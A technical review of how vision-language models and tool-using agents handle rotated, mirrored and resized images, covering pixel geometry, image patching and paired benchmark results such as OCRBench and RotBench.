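# Rotated, flipped and rescaled images: how multimodal agents fail on them, and whether correction tools help

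## What rotation, flipping and rescaling do to an image, and how an agent sees it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photo of a till receipt, it can usually report the correct total. An agent is a vision-language model that can also call tools, such as one that crops or rotates an image, and can see the result before it answers. Both make more mistakes when the image is sideways, mirrored or resized, even though most people would cope by tilting their head or leaning closer.

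Sideways photos are common because of the way cameras save them. A phone records its pixels in the same order however the owner holds it, then adds an Exif orientation tag to the file that specifies how far to turn the picture for viewing. If a program ignores the tag and passes the raw pixels to a model, a receipt that looks upright in the phone's gallery reaches the model on its side. A blog post from the software company Roboflow, *When should you auto-orient your images?*, ranks this among the most common bugs in computer vision projects. The developers of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on a person's own computer, note in *UI/jpeg exif orientation* that its image loader ignored the tag, and that they changed the web interface to turn photos upright before sending them. A security notice, Vulners' *vLLM*, describes the same fault in vLLM, a program for serving models to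 many users.

Front cameras often save selfies as mirror images, so text on a T-shirt or name badge runs backwards. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) give mirrored selfies and confusion between portrait and landscape as the two everyday causes of wrongly oriented images.

The makers of current models admit this weakness in their documentation. OpenAI warns that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down text and images. *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to using images with Claude, lists rotated images among those on which Claude may make mistakes or hallucinate (report things that are not there). Google's first tip for sending images to its Gemini models is to check that they are correctly rotated. None of the three companies gives an error rate. The person with the receipt can't tell whether the total is right just by looking at the model's answer.

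### What happens to the pixels

An image is a grid of pixels, W columns wide and H rows high. Give each pixel a position (x, y), counting columns from the left and rows from the top, both starting at 0. A geometric transformation changes where the pixels lie, whereas blur, noise and brightness change their values. For turns and flips the new position follows from a short formula:

| Transformation | Pixel (x, y) moves to | Undone by | Lettering | Now on the left |
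|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn clockwise | (H−1−y, x) | quarter turn anticlockwise | sideways | what was at the bottom |
| Half turn (180 degrees) | (W−1−x, H−1−y) | another half turn | upside down | what was on the right |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | (y, W−1−x) | quarter turn clockwise | sideways | what was at the top |
| Horizontal flip | (W−1−x, y) | the same flip | mirror writing | what was on the right |
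| Vertical flip | (x, H−1−y) | the same flip | upside-down mirror writing | what was there before |

No two pixels land in the same place, so nothing gets lost and the inverse operation restores the image exactly. (Saving the result as a JPEG can cost a little quality, but that is the compression.)

The formulas also show that some combinations are equivalent to a single operation. A horizontal flip followed by a vertical flip sends (x, y) to (W−1−x, H−1−y), which is a half turn. A half turn followed by a horizontal flip is a vertical flip, so a mirrored selfie that also arrives upside down is an image flipped top to bottom. Any sequence of quarter turns and flips produces one of eight images: the original, three turned versions and four mirrored ones. Tuomas Siipola lists all eight because they are the eight possible values of the Exif tag. Two of them combine a quarter turn with a flip,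 and the order of those two steps matters. Flipping horizontally and then turning clockwise gives the same image as turning *anticlockwise* and then flipping horizontally.

Because different transformations can produce the same image, a test can mark a correct repair as wrong. *Fix Before Search* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces V-QPP-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent repairs damaged pictures before using them to search for information. It includes images rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and images flipped horizontally, vertically or both ways. Flipping both ways is the same as rotating by 180 degrees, so about a third of the flipped images are identical, pixel for pixel, to the same images rotated by 180 degrees. An agent can restore one of these perfectly with the rotation tool, but by the paper's definition of tool accuracy it has picked the wrong tool.

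The difference between turns and flips matters more for reading than their formulas suggest. A reader can see normal letters on a turned page by tilting their head far enough, but no tilt will fix a flipped page. A horizontal flip makes the letter b a d, a vertical flip makes it a p, and a half turn makes it a q. These are all real letters, so a model that reads the shapes as they appear gets a plausible but wrong string, with no obvious sign of an error.

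Shrinking an image does lose information. Halving both sides replaces each block of four pixels with one, commonly their average, and many different blocks have the same average. Enlarging the image afterwards only spreads those averages over more pixels. The decimal point on the receipt may have been averaged into the paper around it, and no later step can recover its position.

Rotation by some other angle, say 10 degrees, falls in between. The turned pixels no longer line up with the grid, so the software has to compute each new pixel from several old neighbours, which softens fine detail. The corners also stick out, so the software either crops them or enlarges the canvas and fills the gaps. A square image of 1,000 pixels a side, turned by 10 degrees, needs a canvas about 1,158 pixels a side, a quarter of which is blank. Zhang and colleagues kept to quarter turns to avoid white borders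 and cropping. This makes the experiment cleaner, because a white border would reveal that the picture had been rotated. But it leaves out receipts photographed slightly askew, which are probably more common than receipts photographed exactly sideways.

### From the file to the answer

Anthropic's Claude models take in images as patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and most models before Claude 4.7 accept at most 1,568 patches per image. An A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels would need 39 × 55 = 2,145. Following the rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the service shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels before it reaches one of these models, then adds a blank strip at the bottom to reach 924 by 1,316, which makes 33 × 47 = 1,551 patches. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 patches, so the page would keep its size.

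Other companies divide images differently. OpenAI uses 32-pixel square patches for GPT-6 Astra and allows at most 2,500 at the "high" detail setting, so a square image 2,048 pixels a side shrinks to 1,600 pixels a side. For Gemini, Google splits larger images into 768-pixel square tiles.

A part of the model called the vision encoder then turns the patches into lists of numbers, usually called features. The language model receives these together with the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, a survey of the field, put this in a formula. The encoder computes features v from the image once, and the model draws each new token x<sub>t</sub> from a probability distribution

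P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub><t</sub>, v, Q),

where x<sub><t</sub> is the text so far and Q is the question. The text grows with every token, while v stays as it was. If the encoder garbled the sideways letters, the model can reason at any length and still have only the garbled version to work from.

A quarter turn doesn't change how much the A4 page shrinks or how many patches it uses (1,551), because the resizing rule treats tall and wide images alike. It does change what the patches contain. The lettering is now sideways, and after a clockwise turn the patch boundaries cut through the lines of print in different places, because the grid starts at the top-left corner and 1,307 is not a multiple of 28.

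The model cannot use the orientation tag, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic passes it a file's metadata. Software has to apply the tag before the image reaches the model. Anthropic lists "orientation correction" among the steps its service performs on incoming images, which presumably means that it turns tagged photos upright. A page scanned sideways has no useful tag, because the scanner could not detect the page's orientation.

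### How an agent uses a tool

An agent can go beyond the fixed v by calling tools. In the scheme Su and colleagues describe, the model can write a tool call instead of an answer, giving the tool's name and arguments, such as "rotate" and "90 degrees". A separate program runs the operation and adds the output to the conversation. If the output is a new image, it is processed like the first, from resizing to features, and the model continues with both versions available. The loop can repeat until the agent gives an answer, and each new image adds another set of patches to process.

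Guo and colleagues let the model write code to perform the operation, so it can use any image function it knows how to program. In one of their examples, the agent flips an image horizontally, sees from the result that this was the wrong correction, and applies a 90-degree rotation instead. The code has to rotate the original image, because rotating the flipped copy would leave the text mirrored.

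The agent in V-QPP-Bench examines the damaged picture only once. It writes a list of operations, the software runs them all, and the model answers from the resulting image. The agent cannot revise a wrong guess before the model answers, so the benchmark's results and those of Guo and colleagues measure somewhat different abilities.

### When the right answer changes too

Turning a photograph can change the answer to "What is on the left?" but not to "What does the sign say?", as the last column of the table shows. A drop in any accuracy figure therefore counts as a failure only if the right answer has stayed the same. Suppose a photo shows a cat to the left of a dog, and an experimenter flips it horizontally, asks what is on the left, and keeps the old answer key. A model that answers "the dog" is right but gets marked wrong.

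Transforming an image can change the correct answer to a question about it, depending on both the transformation and the question. A vertical flip swaps top and bottom but not left and right. Rotating or flipping a chart doesn't change its highest value, though the model must still be able to read the labels to find it, but it may change which bar is leftmost.

Rotation changes what some pictures show, as when a 6 becomes a 9. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests such cases with 68 pairs of natural and icon-like images (136 views) that may be interpreted differently after a half turn. The model sees only one view and has to predict what the other would show, which requires more than reading a rotated image.

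Correction tools also worsen an ambiguity in questions about position. A person who sends a sideways photo and asks what is on the left almost certainly means the left of the scene as they saw it, but a test question may refer to the left of the image as delivered. An agent that turns the picture upright first will answer the person correctly and the test question incorrectly, and the wording may not show which meaning applies.

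### What counts as a successful correction

For questions whose answer stays the same, one can ask how much of the lost accuracy a correction restores. Call this the recovery share:

recovery share = (corrected − transformed) / (upright − transformed)

Suppose an agent answers 80% of questions correctly on upright images, 50% on the same images after rotation, and 71% on the rotated images when it can use a rotation tool. Rotation lowered accuracy by 30 points and the tool restored 21, so the recovery share is 21/30, or 70%. The share is negative if the tool lowers accuracy further. The measure becomes unreliable when the original loss is small. If rotation had lowered accuracy by only 2 points, a chance difference of 1 point would shift the share by 50 percentage points.

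Recovery share also leaves out false corrections, in which the agent rotates or flips an image that was already upright, and these can outweigh the tool's benefit. Suppose 5% of images arrive rotated, and the agent in the example needlessly rotates 4% of the upright ones, which lowers its accuracy on that 4% from 80% to 50%. Over all images, correcting rotated ones adds 0.05 × 21 = 1.05 points of accuracy, and false corrections subtract 0.95 × 0.04 × 30 = 1.14. The agent would do slightly better without the tool, even though its recovery share is 70%.

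To correct an image, an agent has to notice that something is wrong with it, choose the right tool, and set the tool's parameter, such as the angle. The success rates of these steps multiply. For example, an agent that succeeds at them 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with each rate measured only on cases where the earlier steps succeeded, restores about half of the images.

An agent can recognise how an image has been rotated and still enter the wrong angle to correct it. The rotation tool in V-QPP-Bench turns images clockwise, so undoing a 90-degree clockwise turn requires a setting of 270. If the agent enters 90, the image ends up upside down. The direction also differs between tests. *RotBench* (2025), in which models have to name an image's rotation, uses anticlockwise turns.

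Published scores divide the steps differently. Zhang and colleagues score the choice of tool and the parameter separately, but they set the parameter score to zero whenever the tool was wrong, so a low parameter score can result from the wrong tool or the wrong parameter. Guo and colleagues label each training image with a complete operation such as "rotate90" or "flip-horizontal", which merges the choice of tool with the choice of angle.

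An agent that sees its results can correct a wrong angle by trying again. Only three turns are possible, so if rotation is the only problem, trying each one on the original image will eventually produce the upright version. The agent can recognize when to stop only if it can tell an upright image from a rotated one.

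## How much accuracy falls when the same image is transformed

An experimenter can measure how much rotation lowers a model's accuracy by asking it the same question about the same picture twice, once with the picture upright and once with it rotated. The difficulty of the question and the quality of the photo are the same both times, so neither can explain a gap between the two scores. Quarter turns, half turns and flips also preserve every pixel, so missing detail can't explain the gap either. A model that undid one of these transformations perfectly would score the same as it does on upright images.

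In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) rotated or flipped about 70% of the images in two sets of questions about documents and infographics. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 50.2 and 53.8 out of 100 on the two sets. The paper gives no score for the same model on the untouched images, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the rotations and flips and how much from hard questions.

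Even a proper paired test doesn't show why a model failed. The encoder may have encoded the letters badly, or the language model may have misused good features. The test also gives only the net change in accuracy. A loss of 10 points could mean that 10 answers in 100 became wrong, or that 15 became wrong and 5 became right.

This comparison is also unreliable when rotation changes the right answer, as it does for the picture pairs in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*. Qwen3.5-VL-9B, an open model from 2026, recognised 73.5% of the original views and 57.4% of the rotated ones, but the 16-point gap may arise because the second set of pictures is harder to recognise. The paper also includes 342 strings of characters that become other valid strings when rotated. The model read 96.2% of these correctly in both orientations, which is unsurprising because the rotated strings still consist of ordinary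 characters.

### Reading text and answering questions about charts

The most detailed paired results come from Guo and colleagues, who made five transformed copies of two existing benchmarks. OCRBench tests whether a model can read text in images. ChartQAPro contains questions about charts, and the team chose it because a model can reason about a chart without recognising every character.

They tested twelve models that they had not trained themselves, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several open models from the Qwen and InternVL families. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them and the average for all twelve. Qwen3-VL-235B is the "Thinking" version, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

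| Benchmark | Model | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | GPT-4o | 83.1 | 61.9 | 46.6 | 63.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 | 46.6 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 71.5 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 57.7 |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 88.8 | 76.4 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 45.9 | 23.8 | 58.3 |
| | InternVL3.5-30B | 88.7 | 45.8 | 7.2 | 45.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 22.2 |
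| | InternVL3.5-241B | 92.3 | 58.2 | 32.4 | 57.6 | 25.6 | 9.4 | 36.6 |
| | *All twelve* | 86.9 | 65.8 | 51.8 | 65.2 | 33.8 | 17.6 | 46.8 |
| ChartQAPro | GPT-4o | 50.3 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 41.3 | 33.1 | 25.3 | 34.9 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8 | 63.8 | 59.7 | 61.6 | 45.6 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.9 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 46.9 | 35.1 | 26.0 | 39.3 |
| | InternVL3.5-30B | 37.2 | 27.2 | 18.0 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 21.7 |
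| | InternVL3.5-241B | 45.9 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 26.9 |
| | *All twelve* | 46.0 | 35.5 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 26.4 | 23.6 | 30.6 |

Every model lost accuracy under every transformation. The worst case was InternVL3.5-30B, which read 88.7% of the upright text but 5.9% of the mirrored text.

The last column differs from the paper's "Avg" column, which averages all six scores, including the upright one. Including the upright score makes the models look less affected by the transformations than they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro's printed OCRBench average is 62.6, but its mean over the five transformed sets is 57.7. For InternVL3.5-30B, the figures are 33.3 and 22.2. Guo and colleagues describe the column as performance on transformed images. Their average also understates the gain from their own method. On OCRBench, their trained 7B model beats its base model by 20.8 points on transformed images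 alone, rather than the 17.4 they report.

The paper does not report whether the twelve models could call tools during the test. If they couldn't, the figures describe vision-language models that saw each image only once, and an agent with a rotation tool might do better. One of the twelve, Thyme, was built to write image-processing code. Its score fell from 86.3 on upright OCRBench images to a mean of 45.4 on transformed ones. Plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better, falling from 86.4 to 49.9. So either Thyme ran without its tools or it failed to use them well.

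Reasoning at length didn't prevent the drop in accuracy either. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a smaller model of the same kind as the one in the table, scored 13.8 on vertically flipped OCRBench images. One would expect this if the encoder had already garbled the letters, though a paired test can't confirm that it did.

### Which transformations hurt most

On both benchmarks, either flip lowered accuracy more than either quarter turn did for all twelve models. The two quarter turns lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The drop from half turns was between those from quarter turns and flips, with a few exceptions. For example, GPT-4o read upside-down text slightly worse than mirrored text.

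A vertical flip is equivalent to a half turn plus a horizontal flip, and on average it lowers accuracy by about as much as the two combined. A half turn left the twelve models with 60% of their upright OCRBench score, and a horizontal flip left them with 39%. If the two effects multiplied, a vertical flip would leave 23%, close to the measured 20%. Individual models deviate widely from this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 12.6 points higher on vertically flipped charts than on horizontally flipped ones. It may detect an upside-down chart more easily than a mirrored one, but this is a guess.

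Text reading suffers more than chart reasoning, at least in points: the average loss over the five transformations is 40 points on OCRBench and 15 on ChartQAPro. Part of this gap arises because the models had less to lose on charts, where they averaged only 46.0 to begin with. As a share of the upright score, the losses look like this:

| Transformation | Share of OCRBench score lost | Share of ChartQAPro score lost |
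|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 25% | 22% |
| Half turn | 40% | 31% |
| Horizontal flip | 61% | 43% |
| Vertical flip | 80% | 49% |

Quarter turns reduce accuracy by nearly the same proportion on both benchmarks, but the gap is wider for half turns and flips. A model can still see which bar is tallest when a chart's labels are mirrored, but it can't transcribe a mirrored sign. The chart results may slightly overstate the loss, because Guo and colleagues don't mention removing questions about position. A model that correctly names the leftmost bar of a flipped chart could therefore be marked wrong.

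A model's score on upright images does not reliably predict how well it reads transformed text. Of the twelve models tested, InternVL3.5-241B had the best upright OCRBench score and the second-worst mean on transformed images. The correlation between upright and transformed scores across all twelve is slightly negative (about −0.2), but the upright scores are too close together to give this number much weight. Larger models did not always do better either, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B coped better than the 32-billion-parameter model in the same series. On ChartQAPro, stronger models stayed ahead after the images were transformed, but most models lost a similar fraction of their score. Eleven of the twelve kept between 55% and 69% of their upright score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 87%.

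### Questions about ordinary pictures

Losses are much smaller when the questions don't depend on reading. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which covers general perception and reasoning about pictures, and MMMU-Pro, which covers professional-level academic subjects. A vertical flip lowered average accuracy by 10.3 points on MMBench and 4.2 on MMMU-Pro. A horizontal flip lowered it by 6.9 and 3.6.

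These losses are small compared with those on OCRBench, but large compared with those from other kinds of damage to an image. Saxena and colleagues also applied 42 distortions, including blur, noise, fog and compression, at three strengths each. On MMBench, only three of the 42 lowered scores more at full strength than a vertical flip did. Heavy JPEG compression, which visibly degrades a picture, lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one point.

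The models' accuracy without images helps explain the difference between the two benchmarks. Without images, they still answered roughly 40% of the MMBench questions correctly, by guessing or from general knowledge. Adding the images raised accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A vertical flip removed about 22% of that gain on MMBench and about 35% on MMMU-Pro. The images added so little on MMMU-Pro that the 4.2-point loss there isn't good evidence of robustness.

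Saxena and colleagues used the same answer key for every version of an image, so a model that correctly answers a question about position in a flipped image can be marked wrong. The true loss of accuracy from flips is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the published figures.

Saxena and colleagues single out InternVL3.5 as sensitive to flips, and the two InternVL3.5 models had the lowest mean scores on transformed images in Guo and colleagues' OCRBench test. Because the two teams used different questions, this weakness is unlikely to be specific to one benchmark.

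### Why flips might be worse than turns

On average, models read upside-down text much better than mirrored text. Confusion between letters can't fully explain this gap, because both upside-down and mirrored letters can look like other real letters.

The usual suggestion is that models learn mostly from upright images. Saxena and colleagues write that models seem to have strong expectations about orientation and that rotation may be missing or simplified in training data. The order of the losses fits this idea, because sideways text is fairly common, for example on book spines and vertical chart axes, while upside-down text is rarer and mirror writing is rarer still. But neither paper counted how often such images occur in the training data of the models it tested, so this remains a hypothesis.

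If models fail on rotated images because they saw too few in training, training them on more should help. A thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), tried this with Google's open model Gemma-3 and claims that the extra training fully corrected its failures on rotated images. The thesis judged success with four qualitative labels, such as whether the model's description of the scene stayed stable, which is weaker evidence than accuracy on a benchmark. Even a complete fix would show only that training on rotated images is enough to correct the failures, not that a lack of such training caused them, and it wouldn't explain why models do worse on flipped images.

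### Receipts, forms and slightly tilted pages

*Seeing Straight* (Goswami, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) contains the test most relevant to the sideways receipt in section 1. The researchers asked models to extract fields from 347 scanned documents, such as receipts and invoices, first upright and then rotated. They divided the rotated set evenly among four angles, including zero, so about a quarter of it was still upright. The published loss in accuracy is therefore smaller than the loss on the documents that were actually turned.

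If the upright quarter of the mixed set was as easy as the full upright set, subtracting its contribution from the mixed-set score gives an estimate of accuracy on turned documents alone. The published scores of docTR, a conventional text-recognition system without a language model, suggest that this works. It scored 64.5 on the upright set and 15.6 on the mixed set, almost exactly a quarter as much, so it must have failed on nearly every turned document.

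| Model | Upright | Mixed set | Estimate for turned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.3 | 47.8 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 46.6 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 53.2 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 29.1 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.6 | 68.2 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about a third of its accuracy on rotated documents, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same company and generation, lost almost none. Goswami and colleagues suspect that Flash handles rotation internally, but they didn't test this. Results for one model may not apply to a closely related one, so each model has to be tested to find out whether it can read a sideways receipt.

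Flash did worse on a harder version of the task, in which Goswami and colleagues had models transcribe 50 scanned forms, with the rotated copies spread over twelve angles 30 degrees apart. They scored each transcription by how far its words differed from the correct text, with 0 for a perfect match. Flash's error rose from 35.0 on the upright forms to 53.7 on the rotated forms, and GPT-4o's rose from 38.1 to 79.9. On 966 pages in eleven Indian languages, Flash's error rose from 35.0 on the upright pages to 66.4 on the rotated pages.

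Some of these losses come from blur, because eight of the twelve angles are oblique and rotating a page by an oblique angle softens small print. The forms also differ from the receipts in content and scoring, so comparing the two can't show how much worse an oblique angle is than a quarter turn.

Slight tilts seem to do much less harm. In one test, *GeoBench* (2025) rotated the diagrams in its geometry problems by random angles of up to 20 degrees either way, and the Qwen models' scores barely changed. However, many of these problems are poor tests of vision. On five of the benchmark's six tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored less than 9 points higher with the diagram than without it, and tilting a diagram can't lower a score that doesn't depend on it. The sixth task is more informative, because the diagram raised the model's score from 39.3 to 87.5.

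Saxena and colleagues got similar results when they applied rotation and other distortions at three strengths. Even at its strongest, rotation was not among the five most damaging distortions for any of the nine models on MMBench. Models are probably less likely to misread a receipt photographed slightly askew than one photographed sideways, but the evidence is indirect because neither test involved reading fine print.

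### Newer models

None of these paired tests covers a model released after early 2026, so the size of the loss in current flagship models is unknown. The loss may well have shrunk, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still warn users about rotated images.

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (July 2026) tests Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini on eye charts made of the letter E pointing in different directions. The models, all in everyday use, had to report which way each letter points, and their accuracy differed widely. This is only indirect evidence of how much accuracy falls when an image is transformed, because turning the letter also changes the right answer.

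The models in that test ran in consumer chat apps, whereas researchers usually send images through a model's programming interface. One of the four models was 25 to 27 points less accurate in the app, and almost all of the difference came from letters pointing in one particular direction.

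## Whether models can tell how an image has been transformed

A model that misreads a sideways receipt may still be able to tell that the receipt is sideways, in which case an agent could rotate the image and read it again. Questions about an image's content don't test this ability, so a few research teams have tested it directly by rotating or flipping an image and asking the model how it was changed.

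*RotBench* is the most thorough of these tests, but it covers only rotation. Tianyi Niu and three colleagues released it in August 2025 and published it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

### The RotBench test

Niu and colleagues used photos from the internet, mostly everyday scenes, portraits and landscapes. They cropped each to a square, because a tall or wide frame would hint at its rotation. One annotator removed pictures that look much the same any way up, such as a table seen from directly above, and passed doubtful ones to three people, who saw each picture at all four angles. The team dropped a picture if two or more got its rotation wrong.

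This produced a large set of 300 images and a small set of 50 that contains only the doubtful kind. The paper gives the total as 350, but 25 images are in both sets, so there are 325 distinct images.

The model sees each image upright and turned anticlockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and each time chooses which of the four orientations it is seeing. The prompt includes a note that 270 degrees anticlockwise is a quarter turn clockwise. Random guessing would score 0.25. The table shows the share of correct answers on the small set, without any aids. The last column is the average for the 90 and 270 degree turns.

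| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° | Mean of 90° and 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
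| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The human scores come from the three computer science students who did the filtering, one of whom is an author of the paper. Dropping the pictures they got wrong must have raised their scores, but only slightly, because they dropped only two. With 50 images, a model's score near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.14.

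All nine models did well on upright images, but a model that could not detect rotation would also answer "0". Molmo-7B-O, a small open model, scored 1.00 on upright images and 0.00 at each of the other three angles. A high score on upright images is still useful for an agent. GPT-5 never mistook an upright image for a rotated one, so it would have made no false corrections on these pictures.

Most of the stronger models also recognised upside-down images fairly often. Claude Opus 4.1, the only Claude model in the study, recognised just under half of them. Its scores, which are in the paper's appendix, come from a single run.

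No model did well on quarter turns. None of the nine averaged above 0.50 in the last column, which is what a model would average if it recognised every sideways picture as sideways but guessed the direction at random.

### A preference for the answer "90"

Niu and colleagues then made the task easier by giving models only sideways images from the large set, telling them so, and asking which way each had been turned. GPT-4o correctly identified 248 of 300 anticlockwise turns but only 41 of 300 clockwise turns. (The paper's text gives 52 instead of 41, but in its table 52 is the number of anticlockwise turns that GPT-4o wrongly called clockwise.) It got 289 of 600 right, or 48%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 293. Both models called most images anticlockwise and did no better than guessing.

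The paper suggests that a perceptual bias towards anticlockwise turns may be behind this, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-4o seems to favour the answer "90", whichever direction it stands for. In an appendix, the team repeated the four-way test with the angles defined clockwise, so the correct answer for a picture turned a quarter clockwise became "90" instead of "270". If GPT-4o saw most sideways pictures as turned anticlockwise, its scores for "90" and "270" should have swapped. Instead, the score for "90" went from 0.65 to 0.66 and the score for "270" from 0.21 to 0.20. The two-way test is consistent with a preference for "90", since its prompt also used the numbers, asking whether the image was rotated "90 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise".

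GPT-4o's reading scores also fit this explanation. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it read sideways text about equally well whichever way the text was turned, with no sign of the threefold gap it shows when naming the rotation. The two studies used different pictures, so the comparison is loose.

GPT-5 has a different problem. It can often identify which way a sideways image is turned when told that the image is sideways, but without being told, it seems to miss that some images are sideways. In the two-way test on the small set, it got 78% of 100 directions right. In the four-way test with step-by-step reasoning, it averaged only 55% on the same sideways images. If it was equally good at identifying direction in both tests, it recognized about 70% of the images as sideways (0.55 / 0.78) and mistook the other 30% for upright or upside-down ones.

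The paper's counts of GPT-4o's errors also conflict with its accuracy table. According to the text, GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, mistook 459 images at 90 degrees for 270 and 424 images at 270 degrees for 90. Three runs over 300 images give 900 answers at each angle. The table lists 57% accuracy at 90 degrees, which leaves 387 errors in total, fewer than the 459 reported for this one kind. This report uses the table's figures.

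### Captions, depth maps and reasoning

Niu and colleagues tried giving the models captions, boxes around the main objects, scene graphs (lists of relations such as "cow, left, farmer"), depth maps, and maps that colour in each object. They produced each aid from the rotated image itself, so that it contained no information from the upright version. They also asked for step-by-step reasoning and built a "rotation grid", a single picture containing the image and three copies rotated further, each labelled with its extra rotation. In a guided version, they told the model to find the copy that looked most familiar and work backwards from its label.

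These are GPT-4o's scores on the large set:

| Aid | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° | Mean of 90° and 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Caption | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Object boxes | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Scene graph | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Depth map | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Object map | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
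| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Rotation grid | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Guided grid | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Everything together | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o's scores at 90 and 270 degrees vary a lot, but gains at one angle come with losses at the other, so their mean stays between 0.41 and 0.45. The aids changed how often it answered "270" but did not make it better at distinguishing the two angles.

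The scene graphs show one reason the aids were so weak. Any rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees changes every left, right, above and below in a picture, so a correct scene graph of the rotated image should share few relations with that of the upright one. But about a third of the relations stayed the same when the image was on its side. GPT-4o wrote the graphs, and although it was told to describe the image literally, it apparently often described how such scenes usually look. Such a description can't correct a model's view of a picture, because the same kind of model wrote it from the same sideways view.

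Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on other models as well. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.63 to 0.88 at 90 degrees but lowered it from 0.19 to 0.03 at 270. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's scores at all three rotated angles, to 0.12 at 270. In the paper's tables, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 12B all scored lower on upside-down images with reasoning, although the text reports that reasoning consistently helped with them.

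One of GPT-4o's reasoning traces suggests that some wrong answers come from models that perceive the picture well enough. The image was a view of buildings turned a quarter clockwise, which put the sky on the right. GPT-4o located the sky correctly, but wrote that an anticlockwise turn would place it there and concluded that the image had been turned anticlockwise. Its mistake was about geometry, because an anticlockwise turn moves the sky to the left. A single trace can't show how common this is, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

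On the small set, switching from step-by-step reasoning to the guided grid raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average on quarter turns from 0.48 to 0.73, but raised o3's only from 0.47 to 0.53. Weaker models got worse with the grid. For example, a Gemini Flash model (2.5 according to the table, 2.0 according to the text) fell from 0.63 to 0.07 at 90 degrees. The wording of the prompt may have contributed to this, because the version printed in the paper describes two of the three extra copies as turned by 270 degrees, when one of them must be turned by 90. If the models received that version, the grid might work better than these scores suggest.

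Labelled examples didn't help either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score at 270 degrees stayed below 0.10 even with up to 40 images and their correct rotations in the prompt.

The models did much worse when the rotation could be any angle. GPT-4o's guesses were off by 61 degrees on average and Qwen's by 89, compared with 90 for random guessing. An agent may be able to read a slightly tilted photo without correcting it, but these two models could not have worked out how far to turn it.

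### Fine-tuning

Niu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the task, using 1,000 photos from a different collection, and tested it on the large set throughout training. Accuracy stayed high on upright images and rose from 0.05 to about 0.8 on upside-down ones. Accuracy at 90 and 270 degrees fluctuated, rising for one angle whenever it fell for the other.

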